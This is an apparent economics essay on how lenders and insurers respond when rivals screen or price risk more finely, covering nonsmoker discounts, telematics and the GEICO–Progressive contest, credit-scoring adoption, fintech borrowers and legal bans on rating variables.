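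A fully automated lender is vulnerable for a while after a shock. If its competitors tighten their terms and it does not, the borrowers they reject can come to it. Khoei found no meaningful change in the recorded incomes of automated lenders' borrowers, so there is no direct sign that this happened in the pandemic. But competitors' underwriters might have screened on things that nobody recorded.

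Human review can reduce or increase a lender's exposure to adverse selection, depending on how the reviewers work. Reviewers who interview borrowers whose risk is hard to judge from data, see the reasons for the model's predictions, and rarely overrule it could reduce that exposure, though the benefit might not cover their salaries. Reviewers who earn bonuses for volume and overrule the model freely would make the lender less accurate than its competitors, even if they all used the same model. The lender could correct this by limiting overrides or changing the bonuses, and still keep human review.

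All these underwriting studies concern lenders. Insurance underwriters judge different risks using different information, so the gap between their accuracy and that of models could be much larger or smaller.

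## How insurers responded when a rival priced more finely

Insurers have often copied a rival's new pricing variable within a few years, as competitive adverse selection should push them to do. But hardly anyone has measured what the slower insurers lost. The best-known cases also involve a finer model competing with a coarser one, rather than a model competing with an underwriter.

### Smokers, postcodes and credit histories

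British life insurers charged smokers and nonsmokers the same price until the early 1980s, although medical research had increasingly linked smoking to early death since the 1950s. Then a few large insurers offered nonsmokers a discount. Others followed, and within a few years almost all insurers priced the two groups separately.

During the thirty years before insurers rushed to offer nonsmoker discounts, customers knew whether they smoked, so in theory smokers should have bought too much cover and nonsmokers too little. Thomas observes that the market still worked well and that nobody complained of adverse selection. An insurer seems to face little pressure to use a well-known predictor of risk while all its rivals ignore it, but a lot once a few of them start using it.

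Annuity prices changed in a similar way in 2007, when the large British insurer Legal & General began to set them by postcode. An annuity turns a lump sum into an income for life, so it costs the insurer more the longer the customer lives, and people in affluent areas tend to live longer. Other insurers soon used postcodes too.

Suppose each customer pays £100,000 for an annuity, half of them live another 15 years and half another 20, and money earns no interest. An insurer that treats everyone alike can pay £5,714 a year. A rival uses postcodes to tell the two groups apart and offers the shorter-lived customers £6,500 a year. They accept, and the first insurer keeps only the customers who live 20 years, each of whom will cost it about £114,300. Its payments to each customer won't exceed £100,000 until halfway through the eighteenth year, so if it waits to see losses before copying its rival,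 it will act far too late.

American car insurers began in the 1990s to use credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from a customer's credit history. Cather attributes their rapid spread to fear of adverse selection. The scores were also easy to add to an existing price. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, give the usual American formula as it stood in the 2010s:

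price = base rate × driver factor × vehicle factor × location factor × tier factor × coverage factor + loading

The tier factor reflects past claims, traffic violations and financial trouble such as missed payments or bankruptcy. The loading covers running costs and profit. To use a new variable, an insurer adjusts one of these factors, and in nearly every state it has to publish the rule. Its rivals can read the rule and get similar credit data, but according to Cather, insurers treat the strategy behind it as a trade secret. This is one reason outsiders know so little about what slow adopters lost.

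Thomas thinks it plausible that life insurers copied the nonsmoker discount to protect themselves from competitive adverse selection, but warns that they may have just been following fashion. The two explanations imply different results for an insurer that refused to copy. If adverse selection was a real threat, that insurer should have ended up with more smokers than its rivals and paid more claims per policy. If the discount was only a fashion, refusing to copy it should have cost the insurer little. Nearly every insurer copied the discount within a few years, so there were few holdouts left to compare.

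The speed of imitation doesn't settle the question either. Few people die in the first years of a life insurance policy, so insurers that copied so quickly can't have had much claims experience to go on. They may have noticed fewer nonsmokers applying, if they had started asking applicants whether they smoked. Otherwise they acted on a forecast, and their behaviour is better evidence of what their managers feared than of what adverse selection would have cost them.

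### Why telematics spread more slowly

Progressive, a large American car insurer, adopted telematics in 1996, according to Jacobs and Zafar (2025). Jin and Vasserman cite a consultancy's estimate that telematics still accounted for under 4% of the market in 2014. By 2017, insurers with more than 60% of American car insurance business offered some form of monitoring. GEICO, Progressive's closest rival, started its first telematics project in 2019.

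Cost explains some of the delay. A tracking device and its data connection cost about the same for every car, so at first they made sense mainly for drivers with very high premiums, such as teenagers. Thomas predicted that if the cost fell and a few insurers sold telematics to ordinary drivers, careful and low-mileage drivers would join them, and other insurers would have to offer it too.

A rival also can't copy telematics data the way it can copy a credit score. Jin and Vasserman checked the price filings of one monitoring insurer's competitors and found no trace of that insurer's driving data. A competitor could ask new customers how they had scored, but it would have trouble verifying the answers. It has to build its own programme and wait for its own drivers to produce data. In Jin and Vasserman's model, forcing the insurer to share its data would make it collect less.

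Adoption dates make telematics look more important than it was, because an insurer can offer it for years without using it much. For the insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study, public filings suggest a launch date up to four years too early, largely because the filings also covered trials. Insurers received driving data from an estimated 4.4 million American policies in 2017 (Carrier Management, 2018). Worldwide, fewer than 9% of telematics policies based a customer's price for the current period on their driving in that period.

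### What monitoring revealed about a million drivers

The best evidence on how telematics sorts customers comes from Jin and Vasserman's study of a large, unnamed American insurer. Their data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, and include the prices that the insurer's five main competitors in each state would have quoted those drivers.

New customers could plug a small device into their car for up to six months. It tracked mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and sometimes beeped when the driver braked too hard. Volunteers received an immediate discount averaging 4.6%, then a discount on later premiums based on their score, usually around 7%. Only 10 to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring. About a quarter of those who started dropped out, nearly always during a grace period when they could see their likely discount.

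In their first six months, monitored drivers filed about 0.014 fewer claims each than unmonitored drivers who looked the same to the insurer. Safer people may have volunteered, or people may have driven better with a device in the car. Jin and Vasserman separated these effects by following the same drivers after the device was removed, using unmonitored drivers to account for any general trend. Claims rose by 0.009 per driver once monitoring stopped. After adjusting for most drivers having the device for less than the full six months, Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring made drivers about 30% safer while it lasted.

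Better driving therefore accounted for 64% of the difference between the two groups, and selection for the other 36%. Simply comparing the claims of monitored and unmonitored drivers would have overstated selection by a factor of almost three. The distinction matters for competition because a rival loses nothing when another insurer's customers drive more carefully for six months.

The scores still predicted claims after monitoring ended. Over the next six months, drivers who had completed it filed 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. The best-scoring fifth of them filed 60% fewer, and the worst-scoring fifth filed 40% more. Some volunteers had evidently overrated their own driving, or had only wanted the initial discount.

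Thomas treats telematics as a purely competitive form of adverse selection, but the informational form also appears in these data. Careful drivers partly know that they are careful, so they are more likely to volunteer for monitoring, and an insurer without a monitoring programme cannot reward them for driving carefully.

### How much the rivals could have lost

In the three Midwestern states that Jin and Vasserman examined most closely, no other insurer offered monitoring until the second half of 2016, so rivals there were exposed to the kind of cream-skimming that Cather describes. But the claims data come from the insurer that offered monitoring first. They measure how its own customers sorted themselves, and the rivals' losses must be inferred.

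As a rough illustration, suppose 15% of a rival's customers would complete the monitoring, and they file 22% fewer claims than other customers paying the same premium. If the monitoring insurer took all of them, the rival's average claims would rise by 3.4%, which would raise a loss ratio of 75% to about 77.6%. Losing only the safest fifth of these drivers, or 3% of the rival's customers, would cause more than half of that increase.

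An increase of 2.6 points would hurt a business with thin margins, but a price rise of 3.4% would make up for it. The estimate is probably too high for that period, because the rival's ordinary rating factors would already have accounted for some of the 22%, and no competitor wins every customer it wants. It would be too low if many more drivers accepted monitoring, or if a newer device separated safe drivers from risky ones more sharply.

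Drivers were also slow to take better offers. Jin and Vasserman estimate in the full 2021 paper that the average driver gave up $284 a year by not using competitors' prices, more than a third of the average annual liability premium of about $760. In one representative state, the insurer in the study charged an average of $343 for six months of a common level of cover, while the cheapest of its five competitors charged $279. Even so, only 5 to 20% of the insurer's customers left at each six-monthly renewal.

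The customers who stayed had turned down the saving, so it would have taken a larger one to move them. Some may have had good reasons to stay, such as better service. Inertia on this scale would protect an insurer that is slow to respond to a rival whose telematics discount is worth $50 or $100 a year, but much less so among people who are already shopping around.

### Why the unmonitored pool did not unravel

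Monitoring could also have set off a death spiral among the unmonitored customers of the insurer that offered it. The safest drivers would volunteer to be monitored, raising the price for the rest, and each price rise would lead more drivers to volunteer until only the worst refused. The economist Paul Milgrom described this logic in 1981 for any situation in which people can prove they are better than average.

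The pool of unmonitored drivers held together, and 80 to 90% of new customers did not complete monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked monitoring as much as losing $93, although safer drivers minded it less. For most people, that outweighed the expected discount. Competition also helped hold the pool together, because if the insurer had charged unmonitored drivers more, they could have switched to a company that didn't monitor anyone. The insurer in fact charged both groups the same price before discounts.

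In a revised abstract, Jin and Vasserman keep the 30% figure and the finding that safer drivers volunteer, but they no longer mention unraveling. They now say that drivers' reluctance forced the insurer to offer large discounts and limited what it could gain from raising prices afterwards. This changes their explanation of why the pool stayed stable, but not the evidence of low take-up, which comes directly from the insurer's records.

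As long as drivers can buy cover without a telematics device, an insurer has to spend money persuading them to accept one. Competition from ordinary insurers therefore slowed the spread of telematics and weakened the pressure on rivals to follow.

### GEICO's late start

GEICO held out against telematics. Warren Buffett, then chief executive of its parent company, Berkshire Hathaway, was asked about telematics in 2012 and told shareholders that the experiment did not threaten GEICO. In 2021 Ajit Jain, who oversees Berkshire's insurance businesses, admitted that GEICO had "clearly missed the bus".

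The insurance analyst Meyer Shields told Jacobs and Zafar that GEICO had been very good at using credit scores, but that this stopped being good enough when telematics arrived. His description of risk selection as "a relative game, not an absolute game" summarizes competitive adverse selection.

According to Carrier Management, Jain said at Berkshire's 2019 meeting that Progressive's loss ratio was about 12 points lower than GEICO's, while GEICO's expense ratio was about 7 points lower than Progressive's. Jain and Buffett both thought Progressive was better at matching each driver's price to the risk.

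Worse prediction does not explain all of the 12-point gap in loss ratios. GEICO sells directly to drivers and has low running costs, so it can pay out more of each premium in claims. Its expense ratio was 7 points lower, so if the two insurers had predicted risk equally well and aimed for the same profit margin, its loss ratio would have been 7 points higher. The other 5 points are a shortfall in GEICO's profit margin. Telematics could explain some of that shortfall, but at the take-up rate in Jin and Vasserman's data, losing every driver willing to be monitored would explain only about half of it.

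Progressive overtook GEICO in 2022 to become the country's second-largest property and casualty insurer, writing $38.9 billion of premiums that year to GEICO's $38.1 billion. By 2024 Progressive had grown by 54% and GEICO by 9%. Shields blames the gap in market share on GEICO's neglect of telematics. Other specialists quoted by Jacobs and Zafar offer different reasons. Tim Zawacki points to Progressive's success in selling car and home insurance together, which GEICO did not copy. Brian Sullivan sees the neglect of telematics as one sign that GEICO had stopped innovating in pricing altogether.

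The timing is evidence against telematics as the main explanation, because most of the gap opened between 2022 and 2024, when GEICO already had a telematics programme. In those years GEICO was also raising prices and had almost stopped looking for new customers.

### What closed the gap

GEICO lost $759 million on underwriting in the third quarter of 2022. Intelligent Insurer's *Berkshire Hathaway auto unit Geico slips to ever-deeper Q3 loss* (2022) reports that management mainly blamed inflation, which had raised the cost of an average claim. A year later, the quarterly result was $1.81 billion better. S&P Global (2023) estimated that about half the improvement came from items that might not recur.

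The rest had several causes. In the first nine months of 2023, GEICO charged more per policy, received fewer claims and cut its estimates of what earlier accidents would cost, according to CollisionWeek (2023). The average claim still grew more expensive. GEICO also spent 54% less on advertising than in the same months of 2022, and its number of policies fell by more than 12%.

An insurer can improve its loss ratio by raising prices, without predicting risk any better. If it pays $800 in claims for every $1,000 in premiums, raises every price by 10% and keeps its customers, its loss ratio falls from 80% to about 73%. Cutting advertising lowers the expense ratio. It may also lower the loss ratio, because an insurer that stops pursuing new customers wins fewer drivers whose risk it has underestimated.

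Some of GEICO's price rises reflected better risk classification. Greg Abel, who succeeded Buffett as chief executive, told shareholders in 2026 that GEICO had found it was undercharging certain classes of drivers and had worked to separate them from the rest. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from that work and how much from general price rises.

By the end of 2024, GEICO's loss ratio was only about 3 points higher than Progressive's, and its expense ratio was 9.5 points lower. Its profit margin, once 5 points worse than Progressive's, was about 6.5 points better. In May 2025 Jain said that GEICO now matched price to risk as well as anyone in the field, and that its telematics was about as good as anyone's.

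The loss ratios fit that claim but don't establish it. GEICO reached its ratio with fewer customers, while Progressive was adding policies at more than 20% a year. Fast-growing insurers usually take on customers they know less about, which tends to raise their claims. A proper test of parity would compare the two insurers' predictions for the same drivers with those drivers' later claims, and only the insurers have the data.

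### GEICO's results in 2026

GEICO then tried to grow again, and its margin shrank. The full-year figures come from Coverager's *GEICO ends 2025 with $6.8 billion profit*, and the 2026 figures from its *GEICO ends Q2 2026 with $994 million profit*.

| Period | Loss ratio | Expense ratio | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 71.8% | 9.7% | 81.5% |
| 2025 | 72.3% | 12.4% | 84.7% |
| First half of 2026 | 75.3% | 14.0% | 89.3% |

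Running costs account for 4.3 of the 7.8 points of deterioration since 2024. GEICO was spending more on advertising and commissions, and it had begun to sell through independent agents, as Progressive does. None of that is adverse selection, although an insurer has to spend more to find customers when a rival wins them easily.

The other 3.5 points came from the loss ratio. In the second quarter of 2026, GEICO's claims cost 8.8% more than a year earlier, while its premium income rose by only 2.1%. CollisionWeek's *GEICO Second-Quarter Underwriting Earnings Fall 45.4% as Claim Frequency Increases Accelerate* (2026) reports that GEICO had about 2% more policies and that property damage and collision claims were 3 to 5% more frequent. Most of the remaining increase in claims costs came from a higher cost per claim. Meanwhile, average premiums for private cars had fallen.

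GEICO did no better in the third quarter, when its underwriting profit fell to $982 million from $1.77 billion a year earlier (Funk, 2026, *Berkshire Hathaway buys back $9.6 billion of its own stock*). One Berkshire investor told Funk that the decline was an expected result of pursuing new customers again. In the same quarter, Progressive's combined ratio improved to 88.7%, although its premium growth slowed to 4% (Recamara, 2026, *Progressive’s Q3 profit slips 3% despite better underwriting margin*).

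GEICO's worsening claims and Progressive's improving margin are consistent with competitive adverse selection. GEICO may have been attracting drivers whom Progressive had priced more accurately and was willing to lose. But lower prices, spending to gain customers and more expensive repairs would produce the same financial results even if GEICO's predictions were as good as Jain said. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether the extra claims came from GEICO's new customers or its old ones.

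Slower insurers also can't rely as much on customers staying out of inertia. Abel said in 2026 that years of rising premiums had led car insurance customers to shop around at an unprecedented rate. According to Carrier Management, GEICO's number of policies grew by only 2% in the year to March, compared with 11% at Progressive, and GEICO's managers made keeping existing customers a priority. The estimate that the average driver missed out on $284 in savings is for 2012 to 2016, when prices were more stable.

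### Where people still make the decisions

None of these cases involved a model outperforming an underwriter. American car insurers already calculated an ordinary driver's premium from a published formula, and Progressive's advantage was better inputs for it. GEICO responded by improving its own inputs and its systems for using them. The smoking and postcode cases also involved using one more fact to set a price, which an underwriter with a table of rates could have done by hand.

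GEICO did cut its workforce from about 42,000 in 2020 to 28,000 at the end of 2024, and Jain credited the cuts with saving $2 billion a year. Those savings, close to 5% of its 2024 premiums, directly lowered its expense ratio. GEICO would have saved the money whether or not Progressive had better telematics, so the job losses are not evidence that adverse selection drives out human judgment.

Berkshire has not rushed to replace human judgment elsewhere in its insurance business. Jain told shareholders in 2025 that the company was still only dabbling in AI and preferred to wait until the opportunity was clearer. Buffett added that Jain would be a better choice than the best AI product of the next ten years to run a property and casualty insurer with $100 billion to invest. In 2026 Abel described a larger role for AI in building the group's software, but said managers and employees remained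 involved in important decisions.

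## What decides whether a lender invests in better screening

A lender whose applicants are getting riskier can buy a better model, concentrate on borrowers it knows well, or stop making that kind of loan. Some lenders adopt a model even though their applicants haven't become riskier.

### A car lender that adopted scoring

In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) studied an American company that sells used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. It charged close to 30% interest, and fewer than 40% of its buyers repaid in full. Until June 2001 the company didn't look at credit reports. Staff at its dealerships asked applicants about their income, job and debts, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. The company then built its own scoring model. It began to demand down payments of up to $1,500 from the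 riskiest applicants and let the safest ones borrow more.

After the lender adopted scoring, profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan, when the average loan was about $9,000. Before scoring, almost a quarter of high-risk applicants bought a car. The larger down payment cut that share by more than half, and the default rate among those who still bought fell from 70% to 62%. Low-risk applicants bought about as often as before, but they chose more expensive cars and paid interest on larger loans. These figures come from comparing one year with another, so something else may have changed, although the mix of applicants and the sales process stayed much the same.

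The company doesn't seem to have taken low-risk customers from its rivals. It gave people with good scores no discount and made more money from applicants who would have come anyway. The high-risk applicants who could no longer afford its down payment may have hurt rivals more. The average applicant's credit report already showed about nine enquiries from lenders, so these people had tried several lenders. Einav and colleagues do not follow them to other lenders.

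Competition doesn't seem to have prompted the change either. Einav and colleagues knew of no notable shift in the market, and many of the company's executives traced the idea to a senior colleague with a quantitative background who joined in the late 1990s. Developing and testing the model took several years. Most high-risk car lenders still relied on interviews at the time, so a company could pass up $1,000 a loan without a competitor taking advantage.

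The 2009 and published versions of the study differ on whether the model replaced local judgment. In the 2009 version, every dealership became more profitable, but the large differences between them hardly shrank. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013), found that scoring did narrow those differences, as one would expect if some managers had been much better than others at judging borrowers and the score made this matter less.

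### How scoring spread to small-business loans

Banks used scores for credit cards and car loans long before they used them for small businesses, which seemed too varied to score. Then analysts found that the owner's personal credit history was a strong predictor of whether a very small business loan would be repaid. Fair, Isaac, the largest seller of such models, introduced its first one in 1995, built from more than 5,000 loan applications to 17 large banks. *Small Business Credit Scoring and Credit Availability* (Berger and Frame, 2005) reports that 62 of 99 large banks surveyed were scoring small businesses by January 1998.

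Many of these banks were probably trying to save money, not to predict better. Berger and Frame distinguish "rules" banks, which buy scores and base their lending decisions on them, from "discretion" banks, which use their own models along with other information. The rules banks expanded their small-business lending most and rated those loans as riskier than other banks rated theirs, while the discretion banks rated theirs as safer. A rules bank can accept more defaults if it spends much less on each application, so its decision to automate isn't evidence that a rival was taking its good borrowers.

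*The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (Akhavein, Frame and White, 2001) found that larger banks adopted credit scoring earlier, probably because they could spread its cost over more loans. In the published version (2005), the early adopters were banks with more branches.

In the 2001 data, banks with more of their assets in small-business loans were less likely to have adopted scoring. They had the most to lose from worse applicants, so fear of adverse selection should have made them more likely to adopt it. However, these banks tended to be smaller, and the cost of scoring may have deterred them.

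Small banks had a large share of small business lending to defend. The Minneapolis Fed's *Small business loans, small banks and a big change in technology* reported that banks with under $500 million in assets held nearly 60% of business loans under $100,000 in 1996, but only 18% of all banking assets. It expected these small banks to set themselves apart from large banks that treated such loans as a commodity.

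A bank can adopt a scoring model and stay in its niche, as many community banks have. In a 2005 survey analysed in *The Surprising Use of Credit Scoring in Small Business Lending* (Berger, Cowan and Frame, 2009), 46% of 299 community banks used scores for their smallest business loans. Most of these banks relied on the owner's ordinary consumer score, and only 29 let a score approve or refuse an application automatically. Banks that used consumer scores alongside their own judgment lent more after a few years, with no more problem loans than other banks.

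### Why more competition can mean less screening

The car lender could spread the cost of its model over thousands of loans. A lender pays for data scientists and software once, however many applicants it has, so a lender with a small market share gains less from a better model. *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* (Yannelis and Zhang, 2021) uses this fixed cost to challenge the usual argument. Adding competitors shrinks each lender's share, which can reduce screening.

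Suppose 10,000 people each want to borrow €1,000, and 1,000 of them will repay nothing. A lender can spend €150,000 to build a model that catches half of its bad applicants without refusing any good ones. If two lenders split the market equally, each has 500 bad applicants. The model would catch 250 of them and save each lender €250,000, so both lenders build one. If five lenders split the market equally, each has 200 bad applicants and the model would save each lender only €100,000, so none of them builds one.

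Competition also affects how much lenders can charge above their costs. In Yannelis and Zhang's model:

interest rate = δ / (1 − δ) + θ / N

Here δ is the share of a lender's loans that default, so the first term is the rate that just covers defaults. N is the number of lenders, and θ measures how strongly borrowers prefer one lender to another for reasons other than price. The second term is the markup. An extra lender lowers the markup but may raise δ, because everyone screens less. With θ at 10%, the example gives these rates:

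| Bad borrowers in the market | Lenders | Do they build the model? | Rate that covers defaults | Markup | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | Yes | 5.6% | 5% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 | 5 | No | 11.1% | 2% | 13.1% |
| 100 | 2 | No | 1.0% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 5 | No | 1.0% | 2% | 3.0% |

When few borrowers are bad, the model isn't worth building in either market and competition lowers rates as usual, but when many are bad, competition raises rates. In Yannelis and Zhang's full version, lenders choose how accurate to make the model rather than whether to build one, but the benefit of each improvement is still proportional to market share.

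The argument applies more to models than to people, because a lender pays underwriters roughly in proportion to the number of applications. Suppose underwriters could catch the same bad borrowers for €40 an application. With 2,000 applicants, they would cost €80,000 and save €100,000, so one of the five lenders would gain by hiring them even though the model would cost more than it saves. With 5,000 applicants, they would cost €200,000, which is more than the model. Competition that divides a market among many small lenders may therefore help to preserve human review.

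### What happens when refused borrowers go elsewhere

In the main version of Yannelis and Zhang's model, lenders that invest equally in screening all catch the same bad borrowers, so the borrowers one lender rejects don't harm the others. They report that their results hold when they allow for adverse selection. But once some of a lender's rivals have a predictive model, the borrowers they reject can greatly affect its decision to invest in better screening.

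The table shows what the next lender would save by building the model in the market with five lenders and 1,000 bad borrowers. The figures assume that anyone refused by a lender with the model goes to a lender without it.

| Rivals that already have the model | Bad borrowers it would catch | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | €100,000 |
| 1 | 125 | €125,000 |
| 2 | 167 | €167,000 |
| 3 | 250 | €250,000 |
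| 4 | 500 | €500,000 |

If the model costs €150,000, no lender wants to be the first or second to build it. If two lenders build it anyway, perhaps because an executive at each is enthusiastic about it, the other three have good reason to follow. The last lender without the model would have to charge 33% interest just to cover its defaults, so its only real alternative to building one is to leave the market.

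Once all five lenders have the model, each has spent €150,000 to reduce its losses by €100,000 compared with a market where nobody had built one. The winner's curse can therefore lead lenders to invest too much in screening, though they can also invest too little when their market shares are small. Which happens depends on whether a few lenders have already invested. The sudden spread of nonsmoker discounts among British life insurers fits this pattern.

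### Interest rates on American car loans

Yannelis and Zhang tested their argument on car loans from 2009 to 2020, using a 10% sample of records from TransUnion, an American credit bureau. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of lenders' market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.05 for 20 lenders with equal shares. Its average in their data was also 0.05.

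In counties where fewer lenders dominated, interest rates were higher for borrowers with credit scores above 600 and lower for those with scores below 600. An increase in the concentration index from 0.05 to 0.15, equivalent to going from 20 equal lenders to about seven, was associated with a difference of roughly one percentage point for each group. When Yannelis and Zhang controlled for permanent differences between counties, the result for low scores held, but the result for high scores was no longer statistically significant.

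Two other findings suggest that screening is the reason. Borrowers in concentrated counties were less likely to fall seriously behind on payments, in every group except those with the highest scores. Lenders there also made fewer loans to people with low scores, despite charging them lower rates. Lower rates would normally attract more borrowers, so the lenders were probably turning more applicants away.

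Yannelis and Zhang also studied which lenders bought CreditVision, a TransUnion product that adds data on borrowers' past behaviour and ready-made predictive models. In states where the concentration index was 0.1 higher, the share of lenders that bought it was about 10 percentage points higher. This is the most direct evidence that concentration encourages investment, but the comparison is between whole states, which differ in many other ways.

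The county results have a similar weakness. High rates on risky loans may attract more lenders to a county, which would produce the same pattern even if market share had no effect on screening. It is also odd that a lender's share of one county matters, since a national lender can use one model everywhere. Yannelis and Zhang reply that lenders also have to learn about local dealers and neighbourhoods. In support, they find that rates for low-score borrowers fall as local concentration rises, but by less when the lender is large.

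### Buying a model from a vendor

A lender that buys scores one at a time doesn't need a large market share to justify the expense. If a vendor built the €150,000 model and charged €15 for each of the 10,000 applicants, it would recover its costs. Each of the five lenders would then pay €30,000 to save €100,000, so all of them would buy. This is roughly what happened with small-business loans, where 87% of the large banks that used scoring in 1998 relied on an outside vendor's model.

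Vendors weaken the fixed-cost argument less for the riskiest borrowers, because a standard score is often a poor substitute for a lender's own model for them. The car lender could have bought a credit bureau's score, but nearly all its customers were at the bottom of the scale. It needed to separate people who had had temporary financial trouble from those who would keep missing payments, and experts told Einav and colleagues that a specialised model may be better at this. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used American score with a machine learning model and found that the score misclassifies many borrowers, especially those with low scores.

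Buying a model can also be expensive. Vendors often sell data in bulk, as Yannelis and Zhang point out, and a price per applicant that falls with volume favours large lenders just as a fixed cost does. Banks that adopted small-business scoring also took time to learn how to use it. Even so, cheap scores are probably why small banks didn't have to choose between building a model and giving up. They could match their competitors on recorded facts for a few dollars and rely on their own knowledge for the rest.

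### Lenders that specialise

How well better screening works depends on what kind of information competitors acquire next. *Information Span in Credit Market Competition* (He, Huang and Parlatore, 2024) models a specialised bank competing with a general one. Each bank runs its own pass-or-fail test on recorded facts and refuses anyone who fails. The specialised bank also gathers soft information by getting to know the borrower, and uses it to set the interest rate. It offers low rates to borrowers who make a good impression, so the general bank tends to win those who passed both tests but made a poor impression on the specialised bank.

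More accurate tests often help the specialised bank because they leave the general bank with fewer borrowers to itself. The general bank profits from borrowers who pass its test but fail the specialised bank's, since it faces no competition for them. If each test is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, 16% of borrowers fall into this group, good and bad alike. If each test is right 95% of the time, fewer than 5% do. The two banks then compete for more of the same borrowers, and the specialised bank can use its soft information against the general bank more often.

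Technology that records new kinds of facts, by contrast, lets a general bank see part of what only the specialised bank used to know. Farm lenders, for example, used to send an expert to look at crop rotation and the state of the barns, and they can now judge some of this from satellite images. With this information, the general bank is less likely to win borrowers that the specialist knew to avoid. A general bank that is losing good borrowers to specialists may therefore gain more from new data than from better analysis of the data it already has. In the model, though, both banks receive the new technology at once, and a bank that improved alone might benefit from either.

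American data are consistent with specialist lenders winning better borrowers. *Information-Based Pricing in Specialized Lending* (Blickle, He and colleagues, 2023) compared business loans at 40 of the largest American banks between 2012 and 2023. It counted a bank as specialised in an industry if the bank lent much more there than a diversified bank would. Specialised banks charged about 0.1 percentage points less than others for similar loans. By the end of the period, their loans were up to 5 percentage points less likely to run into trouble, in a sample where about 5% of all loans did. Some of this difference may arise because specialised banks are better at helping struggling borrowers, not only because they choose better ones. They may also have better models of their industries as well as better-informed staff.

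German savings banks all use the same formula to rate a business from its accounts, then adjust the rating for soft information such as the quality of its management. Between 2002 and 2006, the smallest savings banks raised borrowers' ratings 3.7 percentage points more often than the largest did; the average rate was 25%. Firms whose ratings were raised this way were no more likely to default than others, so the small banks weren't simply being generous.

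One explanation is that firms with good but unrecorded qualities go to small banks, where someone will notice them, which would leave large banks with firms that have something to hide. The evidence for the second part is weaker, because large savings banks lowered ratings only slightly more often than small ones and the difference was not statistically significant. The records also contain only each bank's own borrowers, so small banks may have customers similar to those of large banks and just look at them more closely.

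Competition widened the difference between small and large German savings banks in their use of soft information. Where rivals had more branches, small banks used more of it on risky borrowers, and large banks used less. The small banks responded to competition by investing in judgment, the opposite of what the simple argument about adverse selection predicts.

### Which borrowers go to fintech lenders

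Fintech lenders should be the clearest case of lenders using better models to take good borrowers from banks. A 2022 study of one platform by Marco Di Maggio and co-authors, which Yannelis and Zhang cite, found that the platform could identify "invisible primes", people with low credit scores who are very unlikely to default. Albanesi and Vamossy's results make this plausible, since if a standard score misclassifies many low-scoring people, other lenders can find good borrowers among them.

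Di Maggio and Yao (2019), in *Fintech Borrowers*, reached a less favorable conclusion from credit bureau data on personal loans from most of the major American fintech lenders. Fintech borrowers earned more than bank borrowers and had missed fewer payments in the past, but within a few months they were about 3% more likely to default than similar bank borrowers with similar loans. The difference was largest among the least creditworthy borrowers, where a lender that could identify people who were safer than their credit scores suggested should have done best.

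Both findings can be right. One platform may be unusually good at choosing among borrowers with low credit scores, while fintech lenders as a group are not. The loans themselves may also cause some of the extra defaults. Di Maggio and Yao found that many borrowers spent the money instead of paying off credit cards, and ended up with more debt than they could manage. A quick online application may attract people inclined to do this, and a model trained on their past payments would have trouble identifying them.

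For banks, it matters whether a fintech lender's good borrowers would otherwise have come to them. A fintech lender that finds invisible primes among people whom banks refuse profits from a market the banks had left alone. It is cream-skimming only if it attracts borrowers the banks would have accepted, such as the well-paid professionals in Di Maggio and Yao's data. Losing those customers matters less to banks if many of them later default.

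A 2015 court ruling made loans above state interest caps hard to sell to investors in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and fintech lending to riskier borrowers there fell by about 17%. If those borrowers had moved to banks, the banks' customers should have become riskier on average. Di Maggio and Yao found no such change, apparently because banks would not lend to the people the fintech lenders had dropped. Because the ruling mostly affected riskier borrowers, it is a poor test of whether fintech lenders had been taking banks' best customers.

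## How law can limit the advantage of finer pricing

An insurer that ignores a useful fact about its customers is exposed to adverse selection only if its rivals are allowed to use that fact. The law can ban insurers from using the fact in pricing, require a single price for everyone, or transfer money to insurers that end up with high-risk customers. It can also require firms to offer human review, which limits how they use a model but not what the model can predict.

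### Banning a rating variable

Insurers can't easily agree to ignore a known risk factor, because any one insurer could then profit by offering low-risk customers a lower price, as Dionne and Rothschild (2014) point out in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*. British life insurers used to charge smokers and nonsmokers the same price, but this ended soon after a few insurers started pricing them separately.

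A legal ban on a pricing factor applies to every insurer at once. The European Union has banned insurers from pricing by sex since late 2012. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets health insurers vary their prices only by age, family status, area and tobacco use.

Insurers can still look for permitted variables that predict the same thing. For example, the European Commission's guidance on the ban allows car insurers to charge more for large engines, even if men tend to drive the more powerful cars.

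Suppose half of 1,000 drivers each cost an insurer $500 a year in claims and half cost $1,500, and the law bans the variable that separates them. One insurer finds a permitted variable that correctly classifies 80% of each group. The drivers it labels low-risk cost $700 on average and the others cost $1,300, so it can still undercut a competitor that charges everyone $1,000 when it insures the drivers it labels low-risk. The ban has reduced the difference between the two categories' break-even prices from $1,000 to $600. But a ban can also widen the accuracy gap between insurers. If every insurer used the banned variable before, none had an advantage, and now the one with the best substitute does.

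### One price for everyone

A uniform pricing rule makes an insurer charge all its customers the same price for the same policy, so it can't use better predictions to offer a discount to low-risk customers alone. Because these customers are still the most profitable, insurers have reason to attract them through advertising or policy design. New York's community rating law did not set off a death spiral, but Dionne and Rothschild report a significant shift towards less generous cover.

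Insurers can use the single price to attract low-risk customers. *Adverse Selection and (Un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets* (Kong, Layton and Shepard, 2024) studies Commonwealth Care, a Massachusetts exchange where four or five insurers sold health cover to people on low incomes. Each insurer offered one plan, and the plans had standard benefits but covered different hospitals and doctors. Healthy people were much more sensitive to price than sick people, so a price cut brought in mostly healthy customers.

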